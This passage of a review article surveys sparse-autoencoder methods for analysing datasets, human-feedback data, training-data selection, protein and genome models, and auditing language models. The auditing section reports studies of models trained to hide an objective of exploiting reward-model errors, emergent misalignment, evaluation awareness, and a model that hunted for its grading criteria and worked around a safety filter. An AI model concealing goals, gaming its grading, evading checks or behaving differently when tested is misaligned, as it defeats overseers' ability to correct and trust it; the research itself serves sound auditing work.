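Both methods use a language model to write hypotheses, but in the SAE method it starts from a shortlist of latents, while in the other it starts from the texts. The SAE method tended to find specific habits, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language model alone tended to find broad qualities, such as flawed reasoning. A habit is not more important to know about just because its frequency differs greatly.

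### Finding concepts that occur together

SAE embeddings can also reveal unexpected combinations of concepts within a dataset. Jiang and colleagues measure these with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln(p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))) / −ln p(i, j)

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of texts that activate latents i and j, and p(i, j) is the share that activate both. If each latent is active in 1% of texts and the two are independent, both are active in 0.01% of texts and the NPMI is 0. If both are active in 0.8% of texts, the NPMI is 4.38/4.83, or about 0.91. The researchers then discard pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those correlations are obvious.

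To test the method, they hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the patterns. A language model given the whole collection found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. With the SAE method, though, someone still has to read through the top pairs of latents, out of about two billion in a dictionary of this size, and decide which matter.

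The most convincing example comes from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open chatbot. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt were associated with a "hope" latent in the response. Many responses to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", a pattern the language-model baseline had missed.

Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit and what triggered it. They found that it had, and that it was most likely to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and featured a character. Such prompts sometimes triggered the phrase even in coding questions, while Meta's own chat version of the same base model never used it. These experiments are much better evidence of a cause than the original correlation. The phrase came from a formatting instruction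 to the model that generated the data.

### Sorting and searching by style

Ordinary embeddings group texts mainly by subject. With an SAE embedding, users can keep only the latents whose labels match what interests them. Jiang and colleagues tried this on 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by content, such as money or distance. Keeping only the 500 latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" grouped them instead by how the writer explained the answer, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since".

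The style groups were less clear-cut. Using only the group descriptions, a language model correctly assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions in each of the three SAE groups, and 42% to 98% in each of the three groups from ordinary embeddings. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs are not trained to measure similarity between texts.

Subject matter causes a similar problem in search. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that repeated itself. Across six datasets, the SAE generally matched or outperformed other search methods on queries of this kind, and combining it with the strongest of those methods improved results further. The SAE did best on texts that resembled its training data, which consisted of chatbot conversations.

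### What human feedback rewards

Developers often train chatbots on preference data, in which people see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The data record the choice but usually not the reason. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapts HypotheSAEs into a method called WIMHF to find the reasons.

The SAE is trained on the difference between the embeddings of two responses. It has only 32 latents, with about four active for each pair. One latent might represent emoji use, with a positive value if the first response uses more emojis and a negative value if the second does. A logistic regression then estimates how each latent affects which response people choose, controlling for length because people often prefer longer responses.

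The latents are useful even before anyone collects preferences, because they can show how the paired responses differ. A dataset cannot measure a preference between two values if both responses always express the same one. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's paired responses differed mostly in tone and in whether the model would engage with the subject, while Community Alignment's differed more in the advice itself.

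The table shows some of the results from four of the seven datasets the researchers studied:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
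| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

Users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, often chose an unsafe response over a correct refusal. The HH-RLHF dataset shows the opposite preference, so training a model on both datasets gives it conflicting signals.

The researchers trained a small reward model on LMArena to predict human preferences. It chose the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard benchmark, where guessing would give 25%. They then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs that most strongly activated the refusal latent. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other areas.

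The sustainability result probably reflects annotators' dislike of digressions rather than hostility to environmentalism. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the responses had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. In addition, 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. A model trained on the data might still learn to avoid the subject, because it can pick up a correlation whatever the annotators meant.

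The 32 latents also leave out a good deal, predicting choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a hard-to-interpret reward model. As a partial check on the latents' descriptions, the researchers looked at 5,000 pairs for which annotators had explained their choices. At least one active latent matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for the same number of random inactive latents.

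The main alternative is to prompt a language model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) does this to compress preference data into a short list of principles. WIMHF found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as this method did, including the preference against refusals, which the prompting method missed. However, Movva and colleagues note that another team found safety problems in the LMArena data by prompting language models and grouping their answers, so prompting can find this kind of fault. Once a developer knows that refusals are the problem, an ordinary classifier could pick out the pairs to correct.

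### Faults in labelled datasets

The same kind of search can show that a dataset is faulty. A latent that separates the classes but is unrelated to the task is a warning sign. The simplest check without an SAE is to read the tokens on which a linear probe scores highest.

| Fault | What exposed it | Did a linear probe find it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmless prompts contained questions | A question-mark latent | Not tested |
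| AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop | A punctuation latent | Yes |
| Many grammar labels were wrong | A latent for ungrammatical text | Yes |

The first fault was in the original harmful-request dataset, which Smith and colleagues later cleaned. The question-mark latent was one of the best at separating the two classes, because the Alpaca prompts included questions while the HarmBench prompts were all instructions. The team doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone unless they had read the data by hand, but they did not try reading a probe's top-scoring tokens.

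Kantamneni and colleagues did try an ordinary logistic regression probe on the second fault, which was in a dataset for training classifiers to tell human writing from ChatGPT text. A single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the last token of each text and found that AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and human texts with a space. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also scored punctuation highest. Counting the last characters in each class would also have revealed this fault, and counting question marks would have revealed the first.

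The third case involves CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76. But when Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels, they found that many labelled grammatical were not. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. The researchers later found that logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences.

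The 25% figure may be too high. In an earlier check by the dataset's creators, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels, and language models may apply stricter or different grammar rules. The SAE latent also comes from a language model, so it may reflect the same rules.

On the sentences where the three models contradicted the label, the latent agreed with the models considerably more often than the logistic regression probe did. A single latent has much less capacity than a full probe to learn labelling mistakes. But all the classifiers had about the same accuracy when the researchers used the three models' verdicts as the correct labels for every sentence, so the latent must have done worse than the probe on the sentences with undisputed labels.

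An SAE still makes this kind of inspection more convenient. Public dictionaries come with labels, so the user can start reading them immediately. An SAE can also list several possible faults separately, while a probe combines everything it has learned into one score. For example, the best latent for identifying headlines from the Obama years had a label about strings of numbers, which have no obvious connection to the task. Since the faults are in the data, a developer can look for them with a small public model before training a probe on a larger one.

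### Choosing training data

Developers can also use latents to decide which examples to train on. Many filters score each example separately and keep the best, which can leave thousands of good examples of the same thing. In *Matched Data, Better Models*, Das, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) instead select captioned images as a set. They train a type of SAE on the data, measure how often its latents occur in a target dataset and choose a subset where the latents have a similar distribution.

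The selection uses a submodular function, which means that each new example adds less value if the set already contains similar ones. A simple example, though not the function used in the study, is √m + √n for a set with m animal pictures and n vehicle pictures. If the set has four animal pictures and no vehicle pictures, a fifth animal picture adds √5 − √4, or about 0.24, while the first vehicle picture adds 1. The method would choose the vehicle picture even if the animal picture had a slightly better caption.

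On DataComp-medium, a benchmark for filtering image-caption data, the method had the best results among those that use no external models, on the ImageNet recognition test and on average across 38 tasks. When external models were allowed, it came within 1% of the best result and used less than a fifth of the leading method's computing time.

Language-model developers have tried the same idea. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses an SAE to choose varied examples for fine-tuning. *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (2026) first sorts examples into broad groups with an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses its input without requiring sparsity. Within each group, it picks examples whose prompts and responses activate latents that the selection does not yet cover.

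No person has to look at the latents, so these methods do not need readable labels. They need only a representation that separates different kinds of example, which ordinary embeddings also provide. The fairest test of the SAE would therefore run the same selection rule on both representations, with the same number of examples and the same compute budget.

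## Auditing a language model for unexpected behaviour

Before releasing a language model, a developer may want to know whether it has learned unintended behaviours. Ordinary tests cover problems someone has thought of, while an SAE can also reveal concepts the auditor was not looking for. Even after giving SAE research a lower priority, Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating mysterious failures.

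An audit with an SAE typically has five steps:

1. Collect transcripts in which the model behaves oddly or has an opportunity to misbehave.
2. Run them through the model and list the most active latents. If an earlier version of the model exists, list the latents whose average strength changed most between the two versions.
3. Read the latents' labels and the texts that activate them most.
4. Form a hypothesis about what the model has learned.
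5. Test the hypothesis by steering with the latents, or by writing new prompts that should trigger the behaviour.

The last step is necessary because a latent for deception may be active both when a model deceives someone and when it reads or writes a story about a liar.

### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers turned this kind of audit into a game. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, make systematic errors. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about such errors, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it began to exploit others too. Finally, they trained it to conceal its objective of exploiting these errors.

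Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) notes that three of them found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

Between them, the successful teams used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. That data included the documents about reward models' errors, so a team could learn a great deal just by finding and reading them. The game therefore shows that SAEs can be part of a successful audit, but not how much they added. The researchers also tried having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which doesn't require an SAE. This can reveal information the model has learned to hide when answering as the assistant.

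### Better questions beat SAE tools

A human team can't repeat an auditing game once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark in which an AI agent does the auditing. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, the stricter of which explicitly penalised confessions.

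The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
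| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

"With generated prompts" means another language model wrote a varied set of inputs and the agent saw all the results. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. So the gain came mostly from using many different inputs.

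The SAE tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts, listed the 50 strongest latents at each token and discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. It provided little benefit on any type of model, perhaps partly because generic prompts seldom trigger a narrow behaviour. For example, none of the tools that used the model's internals helped expose the special treatment of Anthropic researchers, but generated user turns exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

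The SAE clearly helped the agent find one behaviour, which was that some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose latents for regulation and criticism of government pointed the agent to the right topic. But an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised the count to 14, and two of the tools with generated prompts raised it to 15.

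In another case, the agent failed even though the SAE identified the right topic. The audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, which was a small model even at the time, so a stronger agent might make better use of such clues.

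The five tools for examining a model's internals also varied in usefulness with the model's training. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

### Latents that changed during fine-tuning

AuditBench's SAE tool examined only the altered model. A developer usually has the earlier version too, and comparing the two can narrow the search considerably. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) used such a comparison to investigate a strange effect of fine-tuning.

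Earlier research found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues also produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

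To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. They ran 44 test prompts through the original model and nine misaligned ones, and calculated for each latent

change = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

They averaged the changes over the nine models and kept about 1,000 latents with large increases. Then they amplified each one in the original GPT-4o and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

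The second stage mattered because the latents that increased most did not always have the largest effect. The ten selected latents ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase. The most effective, ranked 10th, was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters, and also on jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Many of the others represented kinds of sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour.

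Amplifying the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. The latent could give early warning of misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad training data, it was substantially more active with only 5% bad examples, while the ordinary test first showed misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the misalignment test.

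However, the researchers already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that revealed it. To see how much depended on those prompts, they repeated the first ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so a person reading down the list might have noticed them. Confirming that these latents caused the misbehaviour would still have required a way to test for that misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues add that the case was fairly easy, since the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was prominent.

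The most effective repair was fine-tuning, which did not use the SAE. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of good health advice lowered it to 0.5%.

A difference-in-means direction would be the simpler alternative for steering. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) found that removing such a direction in an open model greatly reduced misalignment. Wang and colleagues had the impression that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they did not measure this. Separate latents did give more detail than one direction could. Amplifying the toxic persona latent led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, whereas amplifying a satire latent produced factual errors.

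The finding also extends beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after similar fine-tuning. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while those for safety and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the personas come from pre-training.

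It is less clear that an auditor needs an SAE to notice differences between models. Jiang and colleagues found SAE embeddings better and cheaper than a language model for comparing chatbots' responses. But a later paper by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) reports in its title that *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

### Evaluation awareness in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used SAEs to audit models before release and describes the results in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

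The researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used the SAE to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, several of the ten latents whose activation increased most represented fake or fictional content. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured latents only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase. Latent activations hardly changed on ordinary pre-training documents.

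Someone still had to decide which latents were important, because the top ten for the same scenarios included latents for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons after field names in structured data.

Next, the researchers steered the model away from these concepts to test whether its behaviour depended on them. They used ten SAE latents and four directions computed without an SAE. For each of the four, they subtracted the activation for one short prompt from that for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

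| Model and intervention | Misaligned actions in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, away from random latents | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, away from test-related directions | 0 to about 9, depending on the direction |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no steering | About 11 |

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. The random latents had less effect on the remarks and none on misconduct, so a general disturbance of the model is unlikely to explain the result.

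The effect was small, though. Most of the directions caused at most five misaligned actions, and there were none in a separate set of scenarios about financial crime. In an earlier snapshot, without steering, the latents only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on these tests.

The SAE had no obvious advantage for steering. At least two directions, an SAE latent and one from the pair of prompts about real and fictional scenarios, increased several kinds of bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations. The SAE was mainly useful for showing that concepts related to fakery had become more prominent during training, without anyone having to name them first.

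A method with no SAE pointed in the same direction. It exaggerates the differences between two models by changing the scores they give to each possible next token:

amplified score = final score + α × (final score − earlier score)

If the final model gives a token a score of 3 and an earlier model gives it 1, setting α to 1 raises the score to 5. With amplification, the model generated statements that it was in a test more often, and often generated them earlier. An auditor can read the result as ordinary text, but will miss any internal change that does not affect the output.

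### Monitoring transcripts from training

By April 2026, Anthropic was also using SAEs to search large numbers of training transcripts for misconduct. For its Claude Mythos Preview model, the researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. An automated system flagged a transcript if a latent's maximum strength was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers removed groups with an innocent explanation, such as fiction, and read the most worrying ones.

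The later filtering matters because a 1% threshold produces many flags when there are many latents. If 50 latents each independently flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts would have at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched a file system for its grading criteria, which it eventually found. A developer would want to know about this kind of behaviour, but a language model given the transcript might have flagged it too.

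Working out what an active latent means is harder. In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script, so the model wrote a version that let the user add the setting later. Latents for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote, although the text mentioned neither. A second tool, similar to an activation oracle, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model represented that it was getting around a check, but not that doing so was wrong.

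Steering also failed to establish what such latents do, because latents related to forbidden actions made those actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. In tests of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers steered with SAE latents and with directions for emotions and personality traits. The reliable effects they report came from the emotion and trait directions, which they had found by contrasting sets of texts. Steering towards calm made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less.

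Anthropic continued this work in later system cards. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

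An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, a judge concluded that the model's internal recognition of a test was connected to a concrete action, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how that recognition changes the model's behaviour. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment would be one way to measure this effect.

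### Tracing the steps behind an answer

An auditor who finds a suspicious answer may also want to know how the model arrived at it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) studies how models reach their answers, using a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025). The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the SAE has latents that can contribute to several later layers. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active latents influence one another and the answer.

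To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step. But they write that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

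Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether such explanations require learned latents. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output. Arora and colleagues say that earlier work compared SAE latents with the entries of this mixed output. They instead used the neurons' activations before the mixing.

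Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for instance, Llama-3.1-8B should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for this preference. They set every unit outside the circuit to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, and m(none) is the value of m when all the units are set to their averages. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3.6 with the circuit and 0 with no circuit, faithfulness is 0.9.

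Switching from mixed outputs to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each unit's influence then closed the remaining gap to Llama Scope's SAEs, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. SHIFT, the method for repairing biased classifiers, worked much better with latents than with neurons, but if that comparison also used mixed outputs, its neuron baseline was weaker than it had to be.

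Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

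Neurons require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, but they are not necessarily easier to understand. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The Dallas results also come from different models, so they do not show whether neurons or transcoder latents would better explain the same answer.

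## Learning from protein, genome and image models

Anyone can check an explanation of how a model answers the Dallas question, because Texas is the obvious link between the city and the state capital. Protein and DNA sequences are much harder to judge. Biologists write a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, as a string of letters such as MGPPGPP, and few people could tell what the protein does by reading it.

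A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns to predict hidden amino acids from the others in the protein. Genome models learn from DNA, for example by predicting which of its four letters comes next. Neither kind needs labels, yet scientists can use their activations to predict a protein's structure or the damage a mutation will do. The models may therefore have learned things about biology that biologists don't know. An SAE could help find them because nobody has to name a concept first, and Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for this use.

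The evidence that this works comes in three grades:

- **Match:** a latent corresponds to a property that biologists have already annotated.
- **Better prediction:** latents predict a property more accurately than a probe on raw activations.
- **Confirmed finding:** a latent suggests something new, and an experiment or fresh data support it.

A match is a reason to look at a dictionary's unexplained latents, but it doesn't teach a biologist anything new.

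### Matching latents to protein annotations

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. Each SAE turned 320 neurons into 10,240 latents. The paper compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of manually annotated proteins. The concepts included binding sites, structural patterns and the signals that send a protein to a particular part of the cell.

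The F1 score for each pair of a latent and a concept combined precision and recall. Precision was the share of the latent's active amino acids that had the annotation. Recall was the share of annotated regions in which the latent was active at least once. A pair counted as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5 on each of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

Counting recall by region instead of by amino acid makes a large difference. One latent responds to two amino acids in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It had no false positives, so its precision was 1. Counted by amino acid, its recall would be 0.011 and its F1 score about 0.02. But it found all 45 of these regions in the test set, so its recall by region and its F1 score were both 1. Scoring by region is sensible for a latent that marks a specific site within a region, but it is generous, since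 one correct amino acid counts as finding the whole region.

Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives the number of latents as 2,309.) Much of this gap comes from the size of the dictionary, since these counts are about 25% of all latents and 14% of all neurons. The number of distinct concepts matched is a fairer comparison, and the latents still did much better, with 143 against 15. Simon and Zou did not train a linear probe for each concept, which is the usual baseline, so their result shows only that latents did better than single neurons.

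They also repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Hundreds of its latents matched individual amino acids, but none matched the more complex biological concepts. This suggests that matches to the complex concepts depend on what ESM-2 learned, not just on patterns in the input. It is better evidence than the earlier tests on random language models produced.

### Filling gaps in a database

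If a latent is active where Swiss-Prot has no label, the latent may be wrong or the database may be incomplete. One latent responds to a single amino acid in a short pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the remaining protein in another database, InterPro. A second latent revealed a missing label for a type of protein-cutting enzyme, which other databases did list. A third suggested the locations of binding sites in certain bacterial enzymes, but the researchers left this for others to test.

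The first two cases show that latents can find labels that are missing from a database, but another database already had those labels. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked whether a BLAST search, the usual way to find similar proteins, would have supplied the missing labels. They also asked whether the labels were already in TrEMBL, which contains automatic annotations. These are the right baselines because a biologist would try both before training an SAE.

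### A virus detector in a genome model

Evo 2 is a genome model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained an SAE on its activations and looked for latents that were more active in stretches of DNA containing a known feature. They found latents for genes, for mutations that disrupt the rest of a gene, and for spiral and sheet-like structures in the proteins that the DNA encodes.

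Other latents marked exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they process its RNA copy, and introns, the parts they cut out. These latents also mapped genes in the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data. This is a useful test on a new species, but a fairly easy one if the training data included elephants.

One latent in Evo 2 responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also responds to CRISPR spacers, the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, so it does not depend on a particular virus's sequence. Evo 2 seems to have learned that viral DNA belongs where spacers occur, so the latent can also respond to DNA that isn't viral.

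Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which suits this task because prophages make up only a small part of a genome:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and misses. Suppose 10 of 100 stretches of DNA are viral, and a detector flags 10, 7 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 94%, but its MCC is (7 × 87 − 3 × 3)/900, or about 0.67. Guessing gives an MCC of about 0.

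| Method | MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad, a conventional detection tool | About 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Evo 2's prophage latent | 0.636 |

The latent matched prophages well for a single unit that nobody had trained to detect them. But its signal was clean in some genomes and very noisy in others, and biologists looking for prophages would do better with geNomad.

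Brixi and colleagues also found the latent active in regions that geNomad had not marked but that contained genes typical of prophages. They suggest using such latents to search for unknown biological systems. LAMBDA gives an idea of how often such searches might succeed. Its researchers manually reviewed 305 unannotated regions that at least two genome models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 possible ones. Most of the rest had only a weak viral signal or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. A user of the latent should expect similar false leads, although LAMBDA's candidates did not come specifically from the SAE.

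*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) also used Evo 2's latents to study possible biosecurity risks. It reports an AUROC of 0.888 for a linear probe that detects regions linked to antimicrobial resistance, and it lists latents that were more active in regions of interest. The researchers selected and displayed these latents on the same data, so they describe them only as candidate associations.

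### What single-cell models have not learned

Single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists would especially like to know which genes control others. Kendiukhov (2026) examined more than 107,000 latents from two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. The latents reflected a lot of known biology, such as which proteins interact and which genes take part in the same process, but they contained very little about which genes regulate others.

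Two genes can become active together because one switches on the other, or because a third gene controls both. A model can predict activity well by learning that they occur together, without learning why. A latent that groups the two genes then matches known biology well but poorly predicts what would happen if someone turned one of them off. Better SAE training would not fix this if the model had never learned to distinguish the two cases.

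### Predicting protein properties

Predictions can be tested on properties that laboratories have already measured. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, compared linear probes on SAE latents with linear probes on raw activations from a larger ESM-2 model. They used four tasks:

| Property | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|
| Local shape of the protein chain | Better in most layers |
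| Where in the cell the protein goes | About equal |
| Heat stability | About equal |
| Whether hamster cells can produce the protein | About equal |

Prediction improved on one of four tasks. Adams and colleagues attribute the improvement to the large number of latents for helices, sheets and disordered regions.

In the probe for whether a protein is in the cell nucleus, the latents with the largest positive weights often responded to known nuclear localisation signals, short sequences that get a protein into the nucleus. For heat stability, many of the important latents detected particular amino acids. One responded to glutamine and had a negative weight, which matches the known tendency of stable proteins to contain less glutamine. This suggests that simple amino acid counts would be a strong baseline for predicting heat stability.

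Adams and colleagues argue that if nobody had known about nuclear localisation signals, the probe would have provided a strong hypothesis. That is plausible, but a meaningful latent is easier to recognise when the answer is already known. They also chose which layers to discuss partly because the latents there were interpretable or notable. One latent that helped predict whether a protein sits in a membrane responded to runs of the amino acid alanine, and the researchers could not explain why. It might reflect an undiscovered mechanism, a bias in the data, or a fault in the SAE or ESM-2. Experiments could distinguish between these explanations, and Adams and colleagues call such experiments a key next step.

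Latents may help more when labels are scarce. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) used six datasets in which laboratories measured how well thousands of mutated versions of a protein worked. They fine-tuned ESM-2 on relatives of each protein, trained an SAE on the result, and fitted linear probes to 8 to 384 measured variants. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured performance, averaged over the six datasets, with variants split at random.

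| Measured variants for training | SAE latents | Raw activations | Model's output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
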